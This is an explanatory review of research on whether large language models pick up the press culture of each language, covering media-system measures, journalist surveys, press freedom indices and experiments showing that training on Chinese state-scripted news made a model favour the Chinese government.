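# Whether language models absorb the press culture of each language

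## The claim and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast collection of text to predict what comes next in a document. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The training text covers many languages, so one model can converse in dozens of them, and its answers to political questions often change with the language of the question. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a small model in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, and it answered that China is an autocratic country. After they trained the same model further on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, it answered that China is a democratic country.

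One hypothesis is that such differences arise because a model picks up a press culture along with the news. "Press culture" here means how the news media of a country or language habitually criticise, trust or defer to institutions. For example, newspapers and broadcasters tend to check a minister's statement in some countries and to pass it on in others.

### What a model could take from the press

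The hypothesis concerns a model trained on text in two languages, one of which has news media that criticise institutions more readily. It holds that the model will treat institutions more critically when users write in that language, even institutions that neither language's press has covered. It also holds that the press text in the training data causes this difference.

Each part of this claim could be false even if the others are true. A model's answers may differ between languages in ways unrelated to press culture. They may match press culture for other reasons, since countries with a controlled press also tend to have different schools, laws and online debate. Or the press may be responsible, but only for the model's answers about the governments that press covered.

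That last possibility requires distinguishing between facts, opinions and norms. Suppose a country's newspapers report that the central bank raised interest rates in June, describe the bank as prudent, and usually print official statements without asking anyone to dispute them. A model could learn the fact about June and the opinion that this particular bank is prudent. It could also learn the norm that official statements should be accepted unless there is a special reason to doubt them. The norm would affect the model's answers about subjects the newspapers never covered, such as a hospital board abroad or a ministry that the user has made up.

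Only the norm is a disposition in the full sense, a stable tendency in how a model answers that shows across many questions, including ones whose answers it has not memorised. A favourable opinion of one government can affect many answers and still be repetition. Favour towards one government also does not imply deference in general. A loyal party newspaper may flatter ministers at home and harshly criticise ministers abroad, and a model that had absorbed both habits would look deferential to anyone who asked only about the home government.

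In their main comparison across countries, Waight and colleagues found that models favour a government more in its own language where the press is less free. When they used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, the trend proved specific to questions about the home country. This fits learned opinions better than a general norm of deference, but the test is narrow because it covers only two superpowers, both of which are discussed at length in every country's press.

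A press can also shape a model through what it leaves out. The same researchers point out in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that where a government forbids critical reporting, text in that country's language may contain less criticism for a model to learn from. Censorship could therefore affect a model even if its developer removed every state outlet from the training data.

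### How a model is made

Before training begins, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, tens of thousands of entries or more. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, then repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. The training procedure looks up which token really came next and adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so that this token would have had a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the prediction loss:

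$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to that token given the text before it. The loss is the average of $-\log p$ over all the tokens, and it has no term for truth or fairness. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with probability one half adds 0.69, and one with probability one in a hundred adds 4.6.

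An invented news item might read, "The transport minister opened the Veldra bridge on Monday. The minister refused to explain why it had cost twice the promised sum." A model needs information about the event to predict "Veldra" and "Monday", and about the newspaper to predict "refused". In a more deferential paper, the second sentence might instead thank the president for making the project possible. A model trained only on such papers might give "refused" a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9 on that token, while one trained on combative papers might give it 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. Learning a paper's stance therefore lowers the training loss, just as learning the facts does. Stance may even help more consistently, since ministers appear in thousands of articles and this bridge in only a handful.

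The example proves less than it seems to, though. A model that has seen both papers does best by learning both styles and using the context (a headline, a turn of phrase, the language itself) to work out which one applies. A model that can continue a deferential article won't necessarily defer to institutions when a user asks a plain question. The hypothesis therefore needs a further step, from what a model can predict to how it answers by default, and much of the disagreement is about that step.

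Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write four more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on sample requests with good replies. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. These stages determine the voice the model uses with users. They can also introduce the developer's rules on political topics and the tastes of whoever wrote and rated the examples.

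Some developers of open-weight models publish the weights from both before and after post-training, so outsiders can look for the stage at which a preference appears. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave models a short story about a clash between two countries, asked which country had acted more justifiably, and recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. This method doesn't require the base model to hold a conversation. The preference is measured as log P(A) − log P(B), where a value of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the first country.

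### Why the prompt language matters

Languages contribute very unequal amounts of text to pretraining. FineWeb, a large filtered collection of English web pages, holds over 15 trillion tokens. Its companion for other languages holds over 3 trillion words across 1,868 combinations of language and script, as Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) report in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. The gap is wide even within Europe. *MrBERT* (2026), which describes models that analyse text rather than write it, reports 6.1 trillion tokens in total, including 4.1 trillion in English, 524 billion in Spanish and 0.64 billion in Irish. The ratio of English to Irish is about 6,500 to one.

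Few chatbot makers publish how much of their training data is in each language. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates this by having each open-weight model generate 100,000 random sequences and counting the languages in the output. The method assumes that a model's output has the same mix of languages as its training data. By this measure, the widely used models lean strongly towards English.

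Having little text in a language could make a model either less or more likely to absorb that language's press culture. The model may fall back on habits it learned from English, or the text may come from very few publishers, whose habits it then learns. Li and colleagues counted web pages from state media, in which they include independent public broadcasters as well as government-controlled outlets. State media supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual collection, compared with 1.0 percent of the Russian pages and 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages. More than half of the Uyghur state media pages came from controlled outlets. These figures cover only the outlets' own sites, so they exclude articles copied onto other sites.

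A question in Persian draws on Persian text, even though the model has also learned from so much English, for two reasons. First, the training loss measures how well the model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and when those are Persian, the best guide is usually what followed similar Persian passages in training. Second, English and Persian use different scripts and have almost no tokens in common, so the model has to learn from patterns of use that the two words for "minister" mean the same thing.

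Language models are surprisingly bad at carrying facts from one language to another. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on two languages and included documents about invented things, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They controlled how often each invented fact appeared in each language. They then compared the accuracy gained from seeing a fact once in the other language with the accuracy gained from seeing it once in the language of the test question. If knowledge transferred perfectly, the two gains would be equal. For English and Arabic, the first gain was 0.9 percent of the second in a small model, so a hundred documents in the other language helped about as much as one in the language of the question. The figure for English and Russian was 1.9 percent, and a model about twenty times larger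 reached 5.9 percent.

This result can occur even without differences in grammar or culture. Gaber and colleagues also trained a model on English together with a copy of English in which every token had a different number. The two "languages" were otherwise identical, yet nothing measurable transferred between them. When the team tied half of each token's internal representation to that of its counterpart, the figure rose to 82.7 percent.

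In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text from which they had deleted every sentence that named the subjects of 500 chosen facts. Most of the facts that the model knew in English did not carry over into Persian. Facts about Persian subjects, which are rare in English text, hardly carried over at all.

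These were small models, and the barrier looks lower in large ones. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) controls for question difficulty and for how well each model reads each language, and finds no significant gap between languages that share a script but 13 percent lower accuracy between languages that do not. Failures still occur in commercial systems. For example, *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered one question correctly in Hindi but often wrongly in Hebrew.

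These experiments tested only facts. None tested whether an attitude towards officials stays in the language in which the model learned it, and attitudes may well transfer differently. The hypothesis requires attitudes to stay at least partly separate between languages. If they transferred freely, the attitudes in English text would presumably dominate in every language because there is so much more of it, and there would be little difference between languages for the press to explain.

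### Four explanations and what divides them

The press view holds that a model gets its manner towards institutions from news text in its pretraining data. Waight and colleagues make the most similar published argument, that government control of the media reaches models through their training data, although their evidence is mostly about favour towards governments. A second view holds that the cause is post-training. Bladon and Bent found preferences between countries in post-trained models that most of the matching base models did not show. The values view holds that a language carries the values of a whole society, of which the press is one expression. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) found that the same model can express different cultural values in Chinese and in English. The measurement view attributes much of the apparent difference to translation,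 wording and scoring. Evidence for this view comes from *Clash of Languages*, in which Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) found that varying the wording and angle of a request changed the political texts of 11 models more than changing the language or the model did.

More than one of these can be true, and researchers can seldom vary one cause at a time in commercial models. Buyl and colleagues (2026) note in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* that the region where a company builds a model affects its choice of training text, the languages it supports and the moderation rules it applies. YandexGPT, from the Russian company Yandex, supports only Russian and English. If its answers lean towards Russian positions, the reason could be the larger share of Russian text in its training or rules that the company added afterwards, and the answers alone are not enough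 to tell which.

Three questions do most to pull the explanations apart:

- Do models really portray governments more favourably in languages with a less free press? If the pattern fades when researchers change the wording, the translation or the method of scoring, the measurement view gains.
- Have models learned a norm of deference, or do they repeat what they have read about particular governments? A norm should extend to unfamiliar institutions. If it arrives together with shifts on family, religion and everything else that surveys of values ask about, the press has no special claim to be its source.
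- Where does the difference sit inside the model, and is it already there in the base model? A difference that appears only after post-training would count heavily against the press view, though Bladon and Bent concede that a base model may hold preferences which their questions fail to bring out.

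## How press cultures differ and how they are measured

The press view predicts that a model treats institutions the way the press it learned from does. Testing this requires a measure of press culture that is independent of the model. Media researchers have produced several by comparing the institutions around the press, asking journalists what they think their job is, and counting what their outlets publish. Some countries look critical on one measure and timid on another, so the choice of measure can determine the result.

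### Media systems in the West and elsewhere

Hallin and Mancini (2004), in *Comparing Media Systems*, compared 18 democracies in Western Europe and North America on four dimensions:

- the structure of the media market, such as whether newspapers reach a mass public or a small political elite
- political parallelism, the degree to which outlets line up with parties or political camps
- journalistic professionalism, or how far journalists follow standards of their own rather than those of owners and politicians
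- the role of the state as owner, funder and regulator of the media

From these they derived three models. In the liberal model (Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada), commercial media dominate and the state intervenes little. In the democratic corporatist model of northern continental Europe, commercial outlets exist alongside ones tied to parties and other social organisations, and the state is active but limited by law. In the polarised pluralist model of southern Europe, commercial media are weaker, the state intervenes heavily, and journalism and party politics overlap.

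The scheme separates criticism from partisanship, which a single scale from deferential to critical would conflate. A party-aligned paper may defend ministers one year and attack them the next, after the other side wins an election. A model trained on such papers might learn to take sides without learning to defer to the government.

The models fit poorly outside the 18 countries they describe, though. Those countries all had competing parties, and their governments could not simply close a newspaper. Political parallelism assumes rival camps for outlets to line up with. In *The societal context of professional practice*, a study of 37 countries, Mellado, Hallin and colleagues (2024) could not place outlets in Ethiopia, Lebanon or Rwanda on a left–right scale, because parties there do not divide along it. All nine of their Emirati outlets came out right of centre. Mellado and Lagos argue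 that the usual measures of the framework's elements do not capture how journalists work outside the West.

Meyen (2018) argues more broadly that research centred on state control underrates culture, audiences and economic pressure. This also matters for the press view. If a newspaper is polite to officials because its readers expect politeness, the influence of the press is hard to separate from that of the wider society.

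### What journalists say their job is

The Worlds of Journalism Study measures press cultures by surveying journalists. In its latest wave, from 2021 to 2025, national teams surveyed 32,354 journalists in 75 countries. Lauerer and Grünewald describe the design in *WJS3 Methodology*. Teams randomly or systematically selected news organisations, then journalists within them. Journalists had to have some editorial responsibility, and either earn half their income from journalism or spend half their working time on it. The target margin of error was at most 5.1 percent, which nine countries missed, including Hong Kong, Hungary and Ukraine.

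Respondents rated 24 roles from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). Hanitzsch, Hamada and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Journalistic Roles*, combine some of these ratings into four indices. The monitorial index covers scrutinising those in power, giving people the information they need to form political opinions, and motivating them to take part in politics. The collaborative index covers supporting government policy and conveying a positive image of political leaders. The interventionist index covers trying to change society, and the accommodative index covers entertaining or advising the audience.

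The raw ratings can mislead, because respondents in some countries rate nearly everything highly. Egyptian journalists average 3.9 on the monitorial items and German journalists 3.7, which would make the Egyptians the keener watchdogs. But the Egyptians also average 3.2 on the collaborative items, compared with 1.3 in Germany. Hanitzsch and colleagues therefore subtract each country's average across the four indices:

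$$\text{centred score} = \text{index} - \frac{M + C + I + A}{4}$$

Here $M$, $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the country's monitorial, collaborative, interventionist and accommodative indices. Their average is 3.7 in Egypt and 2.7 in Germany, so the centred monitorial score is about 0.2 in Egypt and 1.0 in Germany.

By this measure, Denmark (1.31) and Canada (1.29) have the highest monitorial scores, and China (−0.58) and the United Arab Emirates (−0.83) have the lowest. China and the Emirates are also the only countries with a collaborative score above zero. In the raw ratings, Chinese journalists gave 4.40 to supporting government policy and 2.93 to scrutinising those in power, while Danish journalists gave them 1.05 and 4.23.

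Journalists' answers to these surveys may not be fully reliable. Some research teams worked in countries where the authorities keep journalists under surveillance, which gives respondents reason to be careful. Response rates ranged from below 10 percent in nine countries to above 90 percent in others. Tanzania's collaborative score rose from −1.34 in the previous wave to −0.17, and its monitorial score fell from 0.41 to −0.27. Its press culture could have changed that much in a decade, but the shift could also reflect a different mix of respondents or a change in how candid they were.

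### What they publish

A language model trains on articles, so whether it absorbs a press culture depends more on the published news than on journalists' ideals. Mellado and colleagues measured role performance, meaning the journalistic roles that appear in the news itself. They sampled 148,474 stories from 365 newspapers, broadcasters and websites, covering two weeks' worth of sample days in 2020. Native speakers in each country recorded which signs of each role a story contained.

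Signs of the watchdog role include exposing wrongdoing and questioning or criticising the powerful, whether the journalist or a source does so. Signs of the loyal-facilitator role include defending official policies, portraying the elite in a flattering way and praising national triumphs. A story's score for each role is the share of that role's signs it contains. The average scores are low, at 0.054 for the watchdog role and 0.030 for the loyal-facilitator role, partly because the sample includes sport and entertainment. British news has the highest watchdog score (0.095) and Egyptian news the lowest (0.010). Emirati news has the highest loyal-facilitator score (0.190), compared with 0.008 for US news.

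A story can be both watchdog and loyal, or neither. A press that repeats official statements and rarely disputes them would score low on both, so a press with a low loyal score can still be deferential.

These figures do not follow Hallin and Mancini's models. Spain, a polarised pluralist country, has a higher watchdog score (0.086) than Germany (0.062) or the United States (0.054). Political freedom is a better predictor. Mellado and colleagues measured it with an index of liberal democracy and report similar results with the World Press Freedom Index. In political news, democracy predicted less loyal reporting (standardised coefficient −0.22) more strongly than it predicted more watchdog reporting (0.12). *Detached or Interventionist?*, an earlier study of 18 countries, found almost no watchdog reporting in non-democracies.

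Reporting also varies within a country. By Mellado and colleagues' variance estimates, the country accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in loyal reporting across all news and only 5 percent of the variation in watchdog reporting. Outlets within a country account for another 8 percent of the watchdog variation, and the rest lies between individual stories. National differences this small would be hard to see in a handful of articles. A model trained on millions of articles could still learn them, though the differences between outlets would be at least as useful for it to learn.

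Journalists' descriptions of their work can differ widely from what they publish. *The gap between reported journalistic behaviors and role performance* (2019) compares the answers of 643 journalists in nine countries with 19,908 stories from their news organisations. The journalists reported performing every role more often than the stories showed. The gap was largest for the watchdog role and the civic role of giving citizens a voice. The journalists' answers were ratings on a scale, while the stories were measured by counting signs of each role. Because these measures have no common unit, the ranking of the gaps is more informative than their size. The ranking suggests that surveys overstate critical reporting in particular.

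### Press freedom and state control

Reporters Without Borders, an organisation that defends journalists, publishes the World Press Freedom Index for 180 countries and territories. The organisation considers a press free when journalists can gather and publish news in the public interest without interference or threats to their safety. The index combines a count of abuses against journalists and outlets with a questionnaire for specialists such as reporters, academics and human rights workers. These produce scores from 0 to 100 on five indicators, which GIJN (2026) lists as political context, economic context, socio-cultural framework, legal framework and safety. A country's overall score is the simple average of the five.

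UNRIC's *Press Freedom Index* (2026) reports that Norway ranked first in RSF's 2026 index for the tenth year in a row, and Eritrea ranked last for the third. The United States fell seven places to 64th. The average score was the lowest in the index's history, and RSF (2026) put more than half of all countries in its two worst categories. Critics, including Conflits in *The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world* (2026), say that such a ranking can unintentionally favour one outlook, often the Western one, and that it needs more local indicators.

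Yearly scores are difficult to use in research on language models because the training data covers many years. American news in a training collection goes back a long way, and a bad year for American journalists does not make the old articles any less critical. A researcher who compares this year's score with a model's answers assumes that countries keep roughly the same position over time.

State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media, grades outlets rather than countries. It assesses who funds an outlet, who owns and governs it, and who controls its editorial line. Li and colleagues describe its seven levels. At the three most controlled levels, the government decides the editorial line. Outlets at these levels are state-owned media, public broadcasters that the government has captured, or captured private companies. At the other four levels, outlets keep their editorial independence.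 These range from outlets that the state both funds and manages, through those it only funds or only manages, to public media that it neither funds nor manages.

A press can be wary of powerful people even where the state controls no newspapers, because owners also put pressure on journalists. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, found that across 55 countries, journalists reported more pressure from owners where the news audience was concentrated among fewer owners (rank correlation 0.32).

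### Where freedom and criticism come apart

None of the index's five indicators measures how critical the published news is, and Japan shows the difference. In the previous wave of the journalist survey, 90.8 percent of Japanese respondents called monitoring political leaders very or extremely important, and none of the 67 countries had a higher share, according to the Worlds of Journalism Study's *Aggregated Data on Key Variables*. Only 0.8 percent of Japanese respondents said the same of supporting government policy.

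In the 37-country study by Mellado and colleagues, Japanese news has a watchdog score of 0.028, about half the average and the fourth lowest. Kuwait scores slightly higher, at 0.033, although the World Press Freedom Index has ranked Japan far above it for years. Japan's loyal score is also low, at 0.011, so its news outlets seldom challenge or praise the powerful.

A common explanation is the press club, or *kisha* club. Reporters from the major news organisations belong to clubs attached to ministries, police headquarters and political parties, where they get briefings and regular access to officials. A reporter who falls out with an official may lose that access, and all members receive the same material. Japanese outlets do differ little in their watchdog reporting. Which outlet published a story explains 2 percent of the variation in Japan, compared with almost 18 percent in Hungary.

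But content scores alone cannot show that the clubs are the cause. The stories date from 2020, when journalists everywhere were relaying official advice about the pandemic. The sample also leaves out editorials and Japan's weekly magazines, which mostly work outside the clubs and have broken many political scandals. The size of the difference is uncertain too, because a different team coded each country's press, and some teams may have been stricter than others about what counts as criticism.

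If Japan's scores are roughly right, the press view predicts that a model will neither flatter nor probe when it answers in Japanese. A test of favourability alone could miss this, because a bland answer and a balanced one may get the same score. A researcher who relied on the index would expect more criticism in Japanese answers than Japan's news contains.

Mexico shows the opposite mismatch. Violence against journalists greatly lowers its press freedom score, but Mexican news scores 0.063 for watchdog reporting, slightly above American news. In Hong Kong, press freedom changed while journalists' professed ideals did not. The city fell from 80th to 148th place in the index between 2021 and 2022, after Beijing had imposed a national security law and the newspaper *Apple Daily* had closed. Its journalists' monitorial score was 0.80 in the survey waves both before and after these events, though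 the later sample was small and could not include people who had left the profession. What Hong Kong's outlets dare to print may have changed a great deal even if their journalists' ideals did not.

Public funding is an equally poor predictor of deference. British households pay for the BBC through a compulsory licence fee, yet Li and colleagues class it as an editorially independent broadcaster. The BBC receives 40 percent of the British news traffic that Carragher could assign to an owner. BBC services made up four of the 15 British outlets in the content study, and Britain had the highest watchdog score of any country. Differences between outlets explained less than 4 percent of the British variation, so the BBC is unlikely to have been much more deferential than its commercial rivals.

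A media outlet can lose its independence while its funder stays the same. In 2025, State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. Because Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to every year, a Voice of America report from 2015 counts as controlled. Under the older labels, all the American state media pages in their English collection would have counted as independent.

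The index can therefore serve as a proxy for loyal reporting across countries as different as Denmark and the Emirates. It is a much weaker measure of scrutiny among freer countries. Japan, Austria and Britain are all democracies, yet their watchdog scores range from 0.028 to 0.095. Audits that correlate models' answers with press freedom have the same limitation.

### A language is not a country

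Users choose a language, but most of the measures above describe countries. The table below uses four large languages to show how much press culture can vary among countries that share a language. The survey columns give centred scores from Hanitzsch and colleagues, and the news columns give Mellado and colleagues' scores, which range from 0 to 1. A dash means the study did not cover that country.

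| Language | Country or territory | Monitorial (survey) | Collaborative (survey) | Watchdog (news) | Loyal (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | United Kingdom | 0.61 | −1.11 | 0.095 | 0.016 |
| English | United States | 1.01 | −1.09 | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| Spanish | Spain | 0.85 | −1.31 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Spanish | Mexico | 0.58 | −0.95 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| Spanish | Cuba | 0.14 | −0.40 | 0.011 | 0.099 |
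| Arabic | Lebanon | – | – | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Arabic | Egypt | 0.20 | −0.49 | 0.010 | 0.118 |
| Arabic | United Arab Emirates | −0.83 | 0.80 | 0.019 | 0.190 |
| Chinese | Hong Kong | 0.80 | −1.00 | – | – |
| Chinese | Taiwan | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.056 | 0.032 |
| Chinese | China | −0.58 | 0.76 | – | – |

Loyal reporting in Arabic ranges from about the American level in Lebanon to the highest score in the study. "The Arabic press" can only mean a mixture, whose average depends on how much text each country supplies:

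$$S_\ell = \sum_c w_{\ell c}\, s_c$$

Here $s_c$ is the score of country $c$, and $w_{\ell c}$ is that country's share of the news text in language $\ell$. If Egypt and Lebanon each supplied half of a model's Arabic news, the loyal score of the mixture would be 0.064. If Egypt supplied nine tenths, it would be 0.107. A country's population is a poor guide to its share. Li and colleagues count 8.3 million English-language pages from Russian state outlets, more than the 6.4 million from British public broadcasters.

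An average across countries that share a language can also describe a press that exists in none of them, and a model that picks its style by context may learn the styles of Cuban and Spanish newspapers separately. In Chinese, the script is an unusually visible cue to a text's origin, since mainland China writes in simplified characters while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. If press culture shapes answers, a model should reply more critically to the same question when it is asked in traditional characters. But other differences between these societies could also produce that result.

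Researchers can avoid much of the mixing by studying language-exclusive countries, where at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of the official language live. Japan qualifies, while Spain, Egypt and Britain do not. This restriction prevents researchers from comparing countries that share a language, which would best separate the effect of a press from the effect of the language. It also does not remove foreign and exile media. The Russian sample in the content study included Meduza, a critical site that publishes from Latvia, and a model trained on Russian text may learn from Meduza as well as from the Kremlin's own outlets.

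## The view that press text in the training data forms the disposition

The press view is a causal claim, so to support it researchers have to find press text in the training data and show that models learned from it and that this learning changes their answers. Waight and colleagues attempted all three steps for Chinese, and their work is the best evidence for the view.

China suits such a study because its government's involvement in the news can be traced. The Communist Party's Publicity Department suppresses stories and sends newspapers finished articles to print. Members of the team had earlier searched about ten million articles that party and commercial newspapers published between 2012 and 2022, and identified 530,694 that probably followed such a script. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought, which the technology company Alibaba reportedly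 developed with the Publicity Department. These two sets are the study's state-coordinated media, meaning news text that the state scripted or selected.

### Scripted text on the open web

The researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training collection drawn from Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages that many developers use. Its Chinese part holds 189 million documents. They cut the documents into overlapping sequences of five words and compared them by cosine similarity:

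$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are how many times sequence $i$ occurs in each of the two documents. The result is 0 if the documents share no sequence, and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions.

Suppose a scripted article consists of one sentence: "The committee will firmly uphold the leadership of the party." Its ten words form six five-word sequences. A page on a pump maker's website reads, "Our factory will firmly uphold the leadership of the party and sell the best pumps." This sentence has 15 words and 11 sequences. The two sentences share a run of eight words, which contains four sequences, so the similarity is $4/\sqrt{6 \times 11}$, or 0.49. If the page had another 300 words about pumps, it would have 311 sequences and the similarity would fall to 0.09.

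The researchers counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. Two 500-word articles reach that level if they share one unbroken passage of about 104 words. Two assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 and looked for signs of copying, either from one document to the other or from a common source. One found such signs in 86 percent of the pairs and the other in 95 percent.

More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese collection, matched. Documents about football and the weather matched at about that rate, but those that mention political leaders and institutions matched at rates from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword. The same method matched only 0.13 percent of the collection to Chinese Wikipedia, although the amount of source text was similar. A model trained on this collection therefore learns from Chinese text about political leaders and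 institutions, much of which contains the state's own wording.

However, only 12.2 percent of the matching documents were on a known Chinese government or news site, though the team's list of such sites is probably incomplete. The ten sites with the most matches together supplied less than 1 percent of the total, and they include the sites of a biotechnology firm and a machine manufacturer. Waight and colleagues think standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet account for more of the matches than reprinted articles do.

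This strengthens the case that state wording reaches models, but makes it harder to show that the press is responsible. A company that puts a party slogan on its website may have taken it from a newspaper, a government circular or another company.

### What commercial models can reproduce

The makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether these models could complete state-coordinated text from memory. The researchers used a statistical method to select 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished this text from other Chinese web text, and about as many typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and asked for the most probable continuation.

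The researchers counted a phrase as memorised if the model's continuation was close enough to the real ending. They measured this by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other and dividing by the length of the longer one, with a limit of 0.4. By this standard, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorised between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, and ordinary phrases at a similar or lower rate. The team ran the main test in January 2025 and has since repeated it with newer models.

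One of the phrases that a model completed perfectly strings together party slogans such as the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds". Set phrases like this may have only one likely ending, in which case completing them proves little. To check, the researchers collected the continuations of each ten-word opening in about 9.5 million Chinese documents and calculated their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

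Here $p_i$ is the share of cases in which the opening continued in way $i$. An opening that always continues in the same way has an entropy of zero. The median entropy was 0.84 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the ordinary ones, which included website boilerplate such as copyright notices. The state phrases were harder to guess, so easy endings do not explain how often the models completed them.

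A model could still have learned the slogans without being trained on the articles, so the team tested five models on a random three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models produced 50 near-copies, 26 of them from Claude 3 Opus. Some are weak evidence. Xi Jinping's messages of condolence follow a template, for example, so a model could complete one for the Beirut explosion without having seen it. A report on a Chinese interest rate cut in 2015 is stronger evidence, because three models continued it almost word for word and gave both new rates correctly.

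The near-copies suggest that these companies' training data included at least some scripted articles. They don't show how many, or whether the articles affected the models' answers to political questions.

### Training a model on scripted news

The ideal experiment would train a large commercial model twice, once with the state's text and once without it. That would cost far too much. Waight and colleagues instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion weights. Its original training data contained very little Chinese and probably almost no state-coordinated media. They trained three copies, each on a different kind of Chinese text:

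- scripted news
- unscripted news from the same group of 46 newspapers, which is still state-controlled, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
- general web text from CulturaX, matched by length, after removing documents that resembled state-coordinated media

If Chinese text in general made the model favour the government, all three copies should shift equally. If news about Chinese politics did, the two copies trained on news should shift equally. A larger shift in the copy trained on scripted articles would suggest that something specific to those articles contributed.

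Each copy received 64,000 training examples, which were passages of up to 512 tokens, and the team saved a version after every 6,400. To save computing power, they used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of original weights, and $B$ and $A$ are much smaller matrices whose product has the same shape as $W$. In the main experiment, $B$ had 32 columns and $A$ had 32 rows. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix of weights, training would adjust 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

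The researchers then gave every version the same instruction tuning, with 6,706 sample requests and replies, almost all in English. They also tuned the original Llama 2 this way to serve as the baseline. Post-training may well shape political answers in commercial models, but because the tuning here was identical, it cannot explain why these versions differed from one another.

GPT-4o compared each further-trained version's answers to 144 questions about China with the baseline's. The win rate is the share of questions on which the further-trained version gave the more favourable answer. A rate of 50 percent would mean no difference, according to the team's web page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*. After only 6,400 scripted examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the win rate for questions in Chinese was close to 80 percent. The unscripted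 news and the general web text also raised it, but by less.

The win rate measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so it would be 100 percent even if every answer became only slightly more favourable. Waight and colleagues also had the judge rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect. The table below summarises the answers to two of the questions, both asked in Chinese, after training on all 64,000 examples.

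| Further training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but with problems, such as candidates needing government approval |
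| General Chinese web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |

The answers on autocracy follow the order that the press view predicts. The answers on local elections follow it less closely, since general web text produced an answer about as flattering as scripted news did. The answer from general web text was also false, because China has no competitive multi-party system. Single answers like these illustrate the size of the change but cannot establish a pattern.

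The scripted articles are news reports, and presumably few of them discuss whether China is an autocracy. Yet training on them changed the model's answers about leaders, courts, elections and the political system. The model seems to be doing more than recalling sentences, and this is the strongest reason to think that press text can form a disposition.

The disposition mainly concerned China, though. The team also asked about the United States, Britain, Germany, Russia and North Korea, and answers about these countries changed much less. If the model had learned from the scripted news to trust governments in general, those answers should also have become clearly more favourable. The results fit better with a learned opinion of one government, or with the selective deference of a loyal party press.

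### How the effect crosses languages

The scripted articles were in simplified Chinese, and the effect was strongest when the questions were too. It also appeared in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. Waight and colleagues attribute this to shared tokens, because traditional Chinese has the most tokens in common with simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. Japanese uses many Chinese characters, so training that changes how the model handles a character in Chinese can also affect its Japanese.

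This explanation fits the finding by Gaber and colleagues that facts pass more easily between languages when their tokens are linked. Vietnamese, which has borrowed much of its political vocabulary from Chinese but uses the Latin alphabet, was less affected than Japanese. That suggests that the written form mattered more than related vocabulary. But the experiment did not control for differences in the model's competence between these languages.

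English answers about China also became somewhat more favourable. The effect is therefore strongest in one language but extends beyond it, roughly as the press view requires. Because of this spillover, a model's answers in Japanese may partly reflect China's press, which makes it harder to test whether they reflect Japan's.

### How far the experiment carries over

The experiment probably overstates how much the same text would affect a model in ordinary pretraining. Examples that a model sees late in training tend to influence it more than earlier ones, and the scripted news came after everything except the instruction tuning. In a commercial model, the same articles would be mixed with trillions of other tokens. Llama 2 had also seen little other Chinese text that could outweigh the scripted news.

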